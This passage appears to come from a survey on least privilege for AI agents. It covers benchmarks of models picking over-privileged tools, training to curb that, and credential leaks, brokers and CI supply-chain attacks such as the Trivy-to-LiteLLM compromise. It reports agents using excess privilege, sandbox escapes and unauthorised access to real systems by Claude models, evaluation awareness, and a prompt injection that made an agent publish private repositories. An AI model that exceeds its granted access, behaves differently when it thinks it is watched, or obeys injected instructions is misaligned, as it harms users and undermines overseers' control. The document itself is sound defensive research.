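| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 5.5% | 30.7% |
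| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 18.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 11.9% | 20.0% |

The privilege labels lowered the score on every model with much room to improve. The response-time label did not, and it raised DeepSeek-v3.2's score to 30.7%, so the improvement came from the information about privilege rather than the extra text.

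However, labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. On Qwen3.5-397B, early escalation fell by 19.3 percentage points while late escalation rose by 15.1. In one scenario, for example, the agent had to publish an article. Under the default prompt, the model tried one low-privilege tool, got an error and switched to a high-privilege one. With labels, it tried all three low-privilege tools and then used the same high-privilege tool. With both the labels and the instruction, it called the first tool again and published the article.

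Combining labels with the instruction increased safe completion on seven of the eight models, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed more tasks safely with the instruction alone (68.9% and 30.0%) than with both. On five of the eight models, even the best condition left more than two-thirds of the tasks unfinished or finished with a high-privilege tool.

These results probably overstate how well the labels would work in practice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote them without being told which tools the benchmark classed as high-privilege, yet in every scenario the costs perfectly separated those tools from the rest. Real labels would contain errors. In a smaller trial on two Qwen models, most of the benefit remained when 30% of the costs were replaced with random numbers. This is reassuring about honest mistakes, but it also means that a model may follow a wrong label. An attacker who can edit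 tool descriptions could assign a dangerous tool a low cost. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want labels to come from a source that the model's input cannot change, and regard them as an addition to enforcement outside the model.

### Training models to use less privilege

Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, but Yang and colleagues found that such training did not consistently reduce how often two models chose over-privileged tools. They used AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful tasks. On a separate test of harmful requests, the refusal rate rose from zero to 79.5% for Ministral-8B and from 21.6% to 85.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. But Ministral's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and Qwen2.5's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

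A likely reason is that the two tests call for different judgments. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise a bad request. Enrolling a student is a legitimate request, and the agent has permission to use every tool in the scenario. The request gives the model no reason to refuse, so it has to compare the ways of enrolling the student.

They then trained models on that comparison directly. The models first learned from 1,994 worked examples in which an agent weighed up the tools' privileges and retried after temporary errors. After that, reinforcement learning gave them a numerical reward for each attempt at a task. A model gained 1 point for finishing with only low-privilege tools, lost 1 point for using a high-privilege tool before trying all the others, and gained 0.3 for using one afterwards.

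After training, Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The trained Qwen3-4B ended at 39.7%, and a version of it that reasons at length before acting ended at 18.9%. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool selection changed little, with the largest drop about three points. Training improved the models more, and more durably, than an instruction did, but the best of the three still made an over-privileged choice in nearly one scenario in five. Because training gave a small positive reward for late escalation, some of the improvement may be delayed escalation, which the benchmark's score cannot detect.

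The training scenarios followed the same design as the test, including tools that fail once and then work. A model could do well by learning that pattern without learning anything general about privilege. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) provides evidence on this because it trained a model in a different environment and then tested it on ToolPrivBench.

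Their environment had working command lines and tool servers. A program scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting effects. Each task had a sufficient level of each kind of authority, and the model lost reward only for exceeding it. The score also included attempts that the program blocked.

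In that environment, the trained Qwen3.5-4B completed 98.5% of 500 new tasks without excess authority, compared with 64.4% before training. It made no errors on the 200 tasks whose types were absent from the training set. These results come from the best of three training runs, and the other two reached about 86% on a smaller test.

On ToolPrivBench, the same training barely changed the rate of over-privileged choices, from 45.2% to 45.0%. Tu and Tu then continued training on 400 tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench, and the rate fell to 38.1%. Adding an instruction about privilege lowered it to 26.7%. Restraint learned in one setting seems to transfer well to new tasks of a similar form, but poorly to a new kind of choice. Operators cannot assume that a trained model will be as careful with unfamiliar tools.

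### FORTIS and newer models

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes the newest models in these tool-choice tests. The benchmark tests ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two decisions about email, online shopping and files. In the first, the model chooses a "skill", a document that describes a type of work and its limits, from 20 that range from observing to bulk administration. In the second, it receives a skill and has to choose tools that stay within its limits.

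The high-privilege tools are deliberately convenient. For example, a low-privilege email tool can count messages only if the model specifies the folder and account, while a high-privilege one summarises the whole inbox without the model having to specify anything. The prompts never ask the model to prefer less privilege, and the model can't see each tool's privilege level.

| Model | Failed to choose a suitable skill | Failed to choose suitable tools |
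|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.5% | 47.4% |
| Qwen 3.6-Max | 38.5% | 45.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.2% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.7% | 66.6% |

The wording of the request had a large effect. The ten models chose the wrong skill in 3.3% to 16.7% of cases when the request made the necessary level of access fairly plain, and in 75.3% to 87.3% when it hinted at a wider scope than the task needed. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary requests are more like the second, vaguer kind. They also found that larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.4-mini in every setting, while Claude Opus 4.7 did better than Sonnet 4.6 in most.

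Some of these failures are not excessive use of power. The failure rate includes empty or unreadable answers, which account for about 21 of the 51 percentage points in GPT-5.5's failure rate on the skill test. In the tool test, any tool outside the reference answer counts as over-privileged, even if it is no more powerful than the tools in that answer. No model matched the reference answer on more than 2.2% of the shopping tasks, which suggests a problem with those tasks or their answers as much as with the models. The skill test is better evidence, because a wrong choice there counts as over-privileged only if the skill has a higher privilege level than the task needs.

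Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never made an over-privileged choice in ToolPrivBench, but it chose too powerful a skill in about 40% of the FORTIS cases. The descriptions may explain the difference. Many of ToolPrivBench's powerful tools have words such as "admin", "force" or "override" in their names, while those in FORTIS often look like ordinary conveniences. A model can learn to avoid obviously dangerous tools and still accept broad access that looks harmless.

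The tool test also partly supports Crane's complaint that written safety instructions are only advisory. The models were given the full text of the skill's limits and still often chose tools outside those limits. Li and colleagues conclude that a program outside the model has to enforce such limits.

### What a guaranteed alternative leaves out

ToolPrivBench results are easy to interpret because a low-privilege tool is always enough. Two models and human reviewers checked this for every scenario, so a model never needs the more powerful tool. But this also means the benchmark cannot test whether a model recognises when it does need more power. A model that avoided every tool with "admin" in its name would score very well but fail at real administrative work. Tu and Tu included some tasks that require escalation in their second round of training, which prepares models better for such work.

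The tools are also simulated, with scripted errors and accurate descriptions, and no run lasts longer than five turns. Real tools fail in less obvious ways, and many jobs require combining several tools, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a deployed agent will misuse its access. The comparisons between conditions are more useful because the scenarios stay the same while the errors, labels or training change.

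The agent also has access to all six tools throughout. An operator who knew that the task needed only the low-privilege tools could remove the others, and the model's preference would no longer matter. The preference matters most for a general-purpose agent that has to keep powerful tools for other tasks.

### Models that go beyond their permissions

Choosing too powerful a tool from an approved list is different from using access that nobody approved. AI developers measure the use of unapproved access in sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain a program. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported fewer sandbox escapes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The result is also relevant to ordinary users because the publicly available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying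 model with stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

However, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own documentation of a separate set of automated audits. In 43% of transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work.

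Models have also exceeded their permissions outside these planned measurements. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond it, and rated the incident low severity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests.

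Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed some transcripts with internet access, including the fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no other case of similar or worse severity. In all four cases, the model had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

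## API keys and tokens: what they allow, how they leak and how to narrow them

Any tool call a model makes succeeds only if the service accepts the credential sent with it. With a plain API key, the service looks up the string in its records and, if it finds an active match, carries out the request on the account that owns the key. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), stresses that this check doesn't prove who is calling, because any person or program with the key can use the service.

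An OAuth token gives the service more to check. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), explains that many tokens are structured records that name the agent, the user it acts for, the service that should accept the token, and the scope. The service can validate this record itself or check with the authorisation server, which issued the token, that the token is still active. A service that checks with the server every time stops accepting a token as soon as it is revoked. A service that only reads the record keeps accepting a revoked token until it expires, unless the authorisation server sends a separate warning.

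Binding the token to one machine shows that the sender is the program that originally received it, which neither of the other two methods does. The machine holds a private key, and the token contains the matching public key. With each request, the agent uses the private key to sign a short statement that includes the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the token (a fingerprint computed from it). The service checks the signature against the public key. A thief who copied the token from a log cannot use it, because they don't have the private key needed to produce the signature.

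| Credential | Who can use it | Scope | Lifetime | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived API key | Anyone with a copy | Often the whole account | Until somebody revokes it | The owner cancels it at the service, and every program that uses it stops working |
| Scoped OAuth token | Anyone with a copy | The permissions that the user or operator approved | The issuer sets it | The owner withdraws one program's approval, and the others keep working |
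| Short-lived token | Anyone with a copy, until it expires | As approved | Typically minutes or hours | The issuer declines to renew it |
| Token bound to one machine | Only a program that can also use that machine's private key | As approved | Usually short | As for the short-lived token, or the issuer stops trusting the machine's key |

A single token can be scoped, short-lived and bound at the same time. A short lifetime helps most against a thief who finds an old copy. It does little against an attack that needs only one request, because even a one-hour token lasts long enough to send it.

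Binding protects a token from theft but not from misuse. A malicious library on the same machine may be able to request a signature just as the agent does, and an agent hijacked by a prompt injection will sign the attacker's request. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping the private key in dedicated hardware, which makes the key harder to copy but prevents neither attack.

### What a narrower GitHub token changes

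The GitHub assistant described earlier needs only two read-only tools in one repository for the summary, but its older "classic" token covers about 40 tools in each of the user's 50 repositories. Sixteen of those tools can write, so about 800 of the 2,000 combinations of tool and repository can change something.

Parkinson and colleagues mention a reported attack that exploited this excess. Somebody planted an instruction in a public repository that caused an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which users can restrict to chosen repositories and permissions. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a fine-grained token with read access to the one repository would have prevented the attack.

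With that token, the agent program may still offer the model all 40 tools, and the model may still call them, but GitHub refuses every write and every request about the other 49 repositories. That leaves at most about 24 combinations, all reads. The planted instruction can still distort the summary, but the agent cannot read any other private repository or publish anything through GitHub.

The user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. A single token for all three tasks would have to allow reading and writing in two repositories. That comes to about 80 combinations, 96% fewer than the classic token allows. But if one repository is private and the other public, those combinations include everything the reported attack needed.

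The user could instead create a new token for each task. This is safer, but it takes effort every time, and a user who tires of it can go back to the classic token.

### Keys in files, on websites and in the environment

The simplest leak happens when a programmer writes a key into a file and uploads the file to a public repository. GitGuardian, a company that scans GitHub for leaked secrets such as keys, found 1,275,105 for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). Public commits (sets of changes that programmers upload) rose by 42.7% to 1.94 billion. Leaked AI secrets per commit therefore rose by roughly a quarter, so GitHub's growth explains only part of the increase. GitHub's Push Protection filter is meant to stop secrets from being published, but GitGuardian found that keys from newer vendors are much more likely to get past it.

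These counts need some caution. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that GitGuardian's figure for 2024, almost 23.8 million secrets of all kinds, depends on what the company's detectors recognise and how it handles duplicates. Finding a secret also doesn't show that it worked or that anybody abused it.

Even people who work for security agencies can leak credentials. In May 2026 the news site Krebs on Security reported that a contractor for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had kept a public GitHub repository with credentials for several highly privileged government cloud accounts. It also contained files on how the agency builds, tests and deploys its software.

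Credentials now also leak through MCP configuration files, which list the tool servers that an agent program should start or connect to, and often the credentials to give them. Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026* (2026), a vendor's summary of the GitGuardian report, reports 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025. GitGuardian confirmed that 8.8% of them, about 2,100, worked when it found them.

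Any visitor can read a key in the code that a website sends to the browser. Scanning repositories misses keys that appear only on live websites. *Keys on Doormats*, a March 2026 study of running sites, found 1,748 valid keys to 14 popular services. Most of the exposures existed only in the production version of the site.

Programmers often try to prevent these leaks by moving keys into environment variables. This keeps a key out of the source code, but imported libraries and agents that can run commands can usually still read it. If a script prints the environment for debugging, the output goes into the model's context. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) studies such leaks in skills, the packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. Conventional scanners look for keys as strings in source code, so they miss keys in plain-language instructions, printed output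 and environment variables.

A machine can contain many secrets besides the ones configured for an agent, so an operator should count every credential on it. According to Passwork, the Shai-Hulud 2 attack found 294,842 occurrences of secrets on 6,943 compromised machines, an average of 42 per machine, though some were presumably copies of the same secret.

### The LiteLLM header-logging fault

Keys also leak through logs, which operators keep to reconstruct what a system did. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that forwards requests from an organisation's applications to many model providers. On 18 March 2026, its developers disclosed that some of its logs could contain users' credentials in plain text.

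The fault involved guardrails, programs that check requests or responses for problems. It happened in these steps, according to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026):

1. LiteLLM kept the headers of each request in memory while it handled the call. Headers are fields sent along with a request, and the one named "Authorization" usually contains the credential.
2. Operators could add guardrails of their own, and some of these returned the complete request data when a short result would have been enough.
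3. LiteLLM recorded the guardrail's response without removing the headers.
4. The record went to the spending logs, which administrators could read, and to traces (detailed records of each request) in whatever monitoring system the operator had connected.

Operators without such a guardrail were not affected. The fault did not let anyone bypass LiteLLM's login, and requests to the models continued normally, which may have made the fault harder to notice. LiteLLM lists the fault's duration as unknown. The developers fixed the logging in version 1.82.3 and told affected operators to replace any credentials that might have appeared in the logs.

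The fault let everyone who could read those logs do more than their own permissions allowed. An employee permitted to view spending figures could also have used a key that appeared beside them. So could an agent with a read-only tool for searching logs, even though its list of permissions would have looked harmless.

The monitoring company Braintrust made a similar mistake in its LiteLLM integration. *LiteLLM instrumentation may record provider credentials* explains that the software could store provider credentials in trace metadata. The corrected version records only fields that Braintrust knows to be safe. This is more reliable than removing known credential fields, because LiteLLM accepts extra arguments under any name a provider chooses. Braintrust warns that its search for affected traces may miss some credentials for the same reason.

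Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging an identifier or a hash of each token. An investigator can then tell which token was used for a request, but somebody who steals the log cannot use the token.

### Keys in the model's context and in gateways

Users sometimes paste a key into a chat and ask the agent to use it. According to Kenney and colleagues, the agent program may then save the key in the conversation history, the logs and the agent's long-term memory, and the model may write it into code or repeat it in an error report. These systems exist to keep and retrieve text, so the user can't easily find every copy. An attacker can try to extract the key with a prompt injection, possibly weeks later.

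Agents also publish secrets themselves. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined posts and comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found 572 strings that looked like API keys, from 101 agents. At least one had the format of an Anthropic key. Some of these strings may be invented examples or expired keys, because a match shows only that the format is right.

Credentials can also leak through the Model Context Protocol, which lets a server ask the user for more information in the middle of a task. NIST notes that a server could use this feature to ask for a password, and that the protocol includes a warning to developers against doing so.

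Gateways reduce some of these risks because applications no longer need their own copies of each provider's key, but they also put many keys in one place. In June 2024 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing and running AI models, disclosed unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for their hosted applications, and advised them to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish that the intruder took or used every secret, but the platform had to treat all the affected ones as exposed. LiteLLM had a more serious incident in October 2026, when its release pipeline published a version containing credential-stealing malware, as LiteLLM (2026) confirmed.

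### Why deleting the file is not enough

The owner of a leaked key has to revoke it at the service that issued it. Deleting the file that contains the key does not disable the key, because the service checks its own records. Git also keeps earlier versions of a repository, so the key usually remains in the history, and anyone who downloaded the repository has a copy.

Most owners do not revoke leaked secrets. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. Nearly 70% of the same set had worked a year earlier, so owners revoked only about one in twelve of the surviving secrets during 2025. The share still working was higher for newer leaks, reaching 77% for secrets from 2025. These figures cover secrets of all kinds, not just AI keys.

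They also cover only secrets that GitGuardian had already confirmed as valid, so they do not conflict with the 8.8% figure for MCP configuration files. The number of working secrets is uncertain because GitGuardian has no vendor-provided way to test about 46% of the critical ones. A security team that fixes only confirmed secrets will miss the ones that cannot be tested.

GitGuardian attributes the delay to teams' fear of breaking a live system. If nobody knows which programs use a key, revoking it may cause an outage. Teams usually avoid this by creating a new key, moving every program to it and then revoking the old one, but the leaked key stays active during the change. Some services act without waiting for the owner. Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure respond to public exposures by disabling the key, notifying the owner or both, according to *Keys on Doormats*.

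### LLMjacking

LLMjacking is the use of stolen accounts or keys to run language models at the victim's expense. AI keys are attractive to thieves because they give immediate access to an expensive service, with no need to find valuable data first.

The United Nations University (UNU, 2026) describes the risk for organisations whose older Google API keys are visible on public websites. If a key also gives access to Gemini, Google's family of models, a stranger who copies it could run up a bill of thousands of dollars a day, read privately uploaded files, and stop the owner's service by using up the account's quota. By the time the private disclosure period ended on 19 February 2026, Google had started to block exposed keys from Gemini and had promised narrower default scopes for new keys, but had not finished fixing the underlying cause.

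A narrower scope would help with the Google keys where the owner never meant them to reach Gemini. It does not help when the victim's application needs to run a model, because the application requires the same permission that the attacker stole. Spending limits, short lifetimes and bound tokens offer better protection in that case.

### A separate identity for each agent

The first remedy is to stop giving agents their users' credentials. NIST wants organisations to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent. When an agent starts, a provisioning service checks evidence about it, such as which software is running and on what machine. If the evidence is satisfactory, the service issues a short-lived credential and replaces it automatically before it expires.

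Giving each agent its own credential lets an operator shut out one agent without locking out the user or disturbing other agents. Logs can also show that an agent deleted a record on the user's behalf, whereas with a shared credential they would show only that the user deleted it.

Verifying an agent's identity does not show whether it is doing what the user wants. An agent that follows an injected instruction still has a genuine credential and passes every identity check. The scheme also fails if the agent runs under the user's local account, because it can then use any credentials the user has saved. NIST considers the problem harder still for consumer services. A shop or bank does not control its customers' agents, and it may not be able to tell an agent from a person if customers give their agents their passwords.

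### Delegation from the user

An agent with its own identity needs the user's permission to reach the user's data. Kasselman and colleagues recommend OAuth's usual approval procedure, with the agent also proving its own identity:

1. The agent sends the user's browser to the authorisation server, along with the permissions it wants.
2. The user logs in to that server, preferably by a method that resists phishing, and approves the request.
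3. The server sends a code back to the agent.
4. The agent proves its own identity and exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The agent presents the token to the service, which can see both who delegated the authority and which agent is using it.

NIST also points to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which allows more detailed permissions than a fixed list of scopes does.

The weak point is the list of permissions in the first step. The draft standardises how an agent obtains *N*, the permissions a task requires, but assumes that *N* is already known and treats working it out as out of scope. Noyan's experiment, in which a model often predicted too many or too few permissions, suggests that working out *N* is still the difficult part. If the agent requests too many permissions and the user approves them, delegation properly records the excess permissions but does not remove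 them.

### Token exchange

A tool server that calls GitHub for an agent should not forward the agent's token. Forwarding makes the logs confusing and may let an attacker who breaks into either service use the token at the other.

With token exchange, the tool server presents the token to an authorisation server and receives a new one for GitHub. The new token can have a narrower scope and still identify the original user. Surapani and colleagues hold that in a well-designed system, authority only shrinks as it passes down such a chain.

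Transaction tokens apply the same idea to the small programs that make up one service. In an example from Kasselman and colleagues, an attacker finds an access token in a log or crash report and uses it to start a new payment or increase the amount of an existing one. A transaction token contains the details of one transaction, including the amount, so it does not work for another transaction or with a different amount, and it expires quickly.

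The token protects the details of a request only after the issuer has recorded them. If an injected instruction makes the agent request the wrong payment amount at the start, the token will protect that amount. A compromised tool server can also request token exchanges for any user whose token it receives. Some services accept only a fixed API key, which somebody has to store.

### Credential brokers

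A credential broker stores the key and adds it to a request after the request leaves the agent. This fits the IETF draft's strict rule that the language model must not have access to the agent's credentials or to those its tools need. Kenney and colleagues tested a broker called Corvic Security Vault, their own company's product.

The operator creates a "connector", a record containing the key, the web address it is for and the way the service expects to receive it. The agent's code is given only the connector's name and sends an ordinary request, without a key, from a sandbox. Outside the sandbox, the broker attaches the key if the request is going to the connector's address, so neither the model nor the code it runs receives the key.

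On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues ran 16 checks from inside the sandbox, and the broker passed all of them. A request to GitHub succeeded even though the code contained no credential. They found no key in the 20 environment variables or in 12 places where programs commonly store credentials. They sent requests to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained a key. While the GitHub connector was attached, a request to OpenAI's API failed for lack of a credential, as it should have.

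A second connector, for a Federal Reserve data service, did not leak its key, but it did not work. The broker was configured to send the key in a header, while the service required it in the web address.

The vendor's sixteen checks are only modest evidence. They did not cover redirects, in which one server sends a request on to another address, or approved destinations controlled by an attacker. Both are obvious ways to try to extract a key from a broker that uses the destination address to decide whether to supply it.

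Kenney and colleagues also gave each of eight threats a score out of 25, with and without the broker. The scores are judgments, not measurements, but they show where the researchers expect a broker to help.

| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| A user pastes a key into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| The agent finds a key in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| Somebody reuses a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
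| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| A connector has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |

The reported GitHub attack illustrates the last two rows. Every request in that attack goes to GitHub, so a broker with a broad token would attach it both to the request that reads the private repositories and to the one that publishes them. The broker would prevent the attacker from obtaining the token and using it later from another computer, but it would not prevent the private code from becoming public.

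A broker also protects only the keys that people put in it. A token forgotten in a file, like the one in the PocketOS deletion, stays within the agent's reach. Like a gateway, the broker stores many keys, so attackers have good reason to target it. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend separate identities for reading and writing, and tokens for individual users instead of shared administrator tokens.

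### The state of agent identity standards

The recent official work that is furthest along covers tokens in general. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reported that the guidelines recommend how US government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens, including those for API access.

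Work specifically on agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) released a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST followed it with the August post and, on 27 October, a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

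The centre has also published a summary of the responses and now accepts comments continuously. The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the concept paper had "AI". The page still calls the project potential, and the centre plans to use the comments to draft a project description, so detailed NIST instructions for agents are not yet available.

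By September 2026, an IETF working group on software identities had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, but it does not make the draft a standard, and the contents may change.

The draft adds no new protocol. IDPro's *Assembly Required* complains that new proposals for agent identity keep reinventing token formats and other things that already work at very large scale, and argues that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." This is convincing for identity, delegation and token exchange, where the draft mostly combines existing specifications, but less so for deciding which permissions an agent should have. An agent could follow every rule in the draft and still hold a token that covers all 50 repositories, because the draft leaves out of scope how a task is translated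 into permissions and what format the operator's policy takes. It also says that asking a user for confirmation in the middle of a task may need further design.

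## Deployment scripts and the credentials they hold

A key for publishing software is unusually powerful, because whatever its holder uploads will run on the machines of everyone who installs the package. Maintainers usually give the key to a release pipeline rather than use it by hand, and the pipeline also runs a lot of code that other people wrote.

On GitHub, a maintainer describes a pipeline in a workflow, a file that lists what to run and which events start it, such as a code change or a new issue. A workflow has one or more jobs, and each job carries out a series of steps on a machine called a runner. A step is either a typed command or a plugin, a ready-made component that usually comes from somebody else. (GitHub calls these plugins "actions".)

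### From a code change to a published package

Suppose the maintainers of a Python library merge a change, and the pipeline then publishes a new version on PyPI. GitHub issues each job a token for working on the repository and revokes it when the job ends. The maintainers have stored the pipeline's other credentials in advance.

| Step | What it does | Credential it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Check out | Copies the source code to the runner | Repository token, read access |
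| Install | Downloads the libraries that the code imports | None, if the libraries are public |
| Test | Runs the code | Usually none, sometimes a test key for an outside service |
| Scan | Looks for known security flaws | None, once the code is on the runner |
| Build | Packs the code into the file that users install | None |
| Sign | Signs that file | Signing key |
| Publish | Uploads the file to PyPI | PyPI key |

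If all seven steps run in one job and the keys are in environment variables, every step can read every credential in the table. Leaving a key out of a step's settings may not prevent that step from reading it. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) found in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* that GitHub wrote every secret a workflow referenced to a file on the runner, where any step could read it.

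Giving tests and scans access to a publishing key is risky and unnecessary. They don't need to publish anything, and they run the most unfamiliar code, including the libraries, the testing tools, the scanner itself and, in some projects, a stranger's proposed change. The usual remedy is to publish from a separate job and make the key available only there.

This protects the key, but malicious code in the build job can still alter the package, because the publishing job uploads whatever the build job produces.

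### Where the 99.8% figure comes from

Parkinson and colleagues, in their paper on elastic least privilege, cite a 2022 study by Koishybayev and colleagues for the finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Koishybayev's team searched an archive of public GitHub events from 2019 to July 2021 for repositories where GitHub's automation account had been active. After they removed copies of other repositories and those without workflows, 213,854 repositories with 447,238 workflows remained.

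At the time, GitHub gave every workflow write access to its repository by default, even a workflow triggered by a comment on an issue. Developers could change this by adding a "permissions" field to the workflow file. Only 900 files, or 0.2%, had one, and the researchers counted the rest as over-privileged.

The figure therefore shows how many developers left the default alone, without comparing each workflow's permissions with its needs. Koishybayev and colleagues justified the shortcut by arguing that a pipeline should not normally change source code at all. But they had selected repositories where automation was already doing something visible, so some of the workflows probably did need write access. An owner can also change the default in the repository's settings, which a workflow file doesn't show.

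GitHub Actions workflows still commonly omit the permissions field. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found no permissions declaration in 71.2% of the workflows it sampled.

Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025), in *Granite*, come closer to measuring excess permissions. In a revised version with data from October 2026, they examined 12,915 jobs from popular repositories and looked up the permissions each plugin needs. They call a job over-privileged if one of its steps holds a permission that only another step needs, and 46.3% of the jobs met that definition.

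The share is that low mainly because many jobs had only one step with known permissions, or none, and so could not count as over-privileged. Of the 6,175 jobs with several such steps, 97% were over-privileged. Much of the excess was harmless, though. When 39 jobs were run to see which permissions their steps used, 38 were over-privileged, but the number fell to 14 when permission to read public data was ignored.

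Their remedy, Granite, works like a credential broker for each step, supplying the real token only for requests that the step's policy allows. In over-privileged jobs, it removed write access from about 83% of the steps that had it. It also blocked all ten attacks that the researchers staged, and made steps 7.9% slower on average. Granite covers only GitHub's repository token, so a PyPI key in an environment variable would still be readable.

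### Version tags and content hashes

A workflow must specify which version of each plugin to run. Most use a tag, a label such as "v2" that points to one commit in the plugin's repository. Anyone with enough access to that repository can move the tag to another commit. Every workflow that uses the tag will then run different code, even though nobody has edited it.

A commit hash is computed from the commit's contents, so altered code has a different hash. A workflow that specifies the hash therefore keeps getting the code its author chose. GitHub recommends specifying the hash, but Koishybayev and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of repositories did so.

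In March 2025 an attacker exploited the difference by moving several tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a popular plugin that lists the files a change affects, to a malicious commit. The commit's code copied credentials from the runner's memory into the workflow logs. Moazen and colleagues cite an estimate of 23,000 affected repositories.

A hash guarantees that the code hasn't changed, but the original code may have been unsafe. The hash also covers only the plugin's own repository, so a plugin that downloads another program each time it runs can still change its behaviour. Somebody also has to update the hash to receive security fixes.

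### From Trivy to LiteLLM

In March 2026, LiteLLM, the gateway whose logs had exposed credentials earlier that month, had its publishing key stolen through a compromised security scanner, Trivy, a free tool maintained by Aqua Security. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) covers the early steps of the attack, and LiteLLM's own reports cover the rest.

1. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub pipeline and took a privileged access token.
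2. On 1 March, the Trivy team disclosed the theft and replaced its credentials. It missed some, so the attackers still had access.
3. On 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub plugin to malicious commits, along with all seven tags of a companion plugin. They also used a compromised service account to start Trivy's release automation, which published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4.
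4. LiteLLM's pipeline ran a compromised copy of Trivy, which could read the PyPI token in the environment.
5. On 24 March at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used LiteLLM's publishing access to upload version 1.82.7 to PyPI. Version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards.

The attack on Trivy was hard to notice. The attackers copied the author, date and message of each original commit, and their code ran before the real scan, so users still got the results they expected. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) considers it highly likely that the attackers used the token stolen in February. Aqua confirms only that some credentials had remained valid.

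Aqua gives two inconsistent explanations for the one tag that the attackers left alone. One is that it was protected by GitHub's immutable releases, a feature meant to prevent changes to a published version. The other is that the tag already pointed to the commit on which the attackers based their own, so moving it would have achieved little and might have attracted attention. Only the first would be evidence that the feature works. Aqua also warns that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the malicious tags, and recommends relying on commit hashes instead.

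Containing the attack took several attempts. Aqua dates containment to about 20:38 UTC on 19 March, but lists the main plugin as dangerous until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions of Trivy as Docker images, which package a program with everything it needs to run.

#### Why the scanner could read the publishing key

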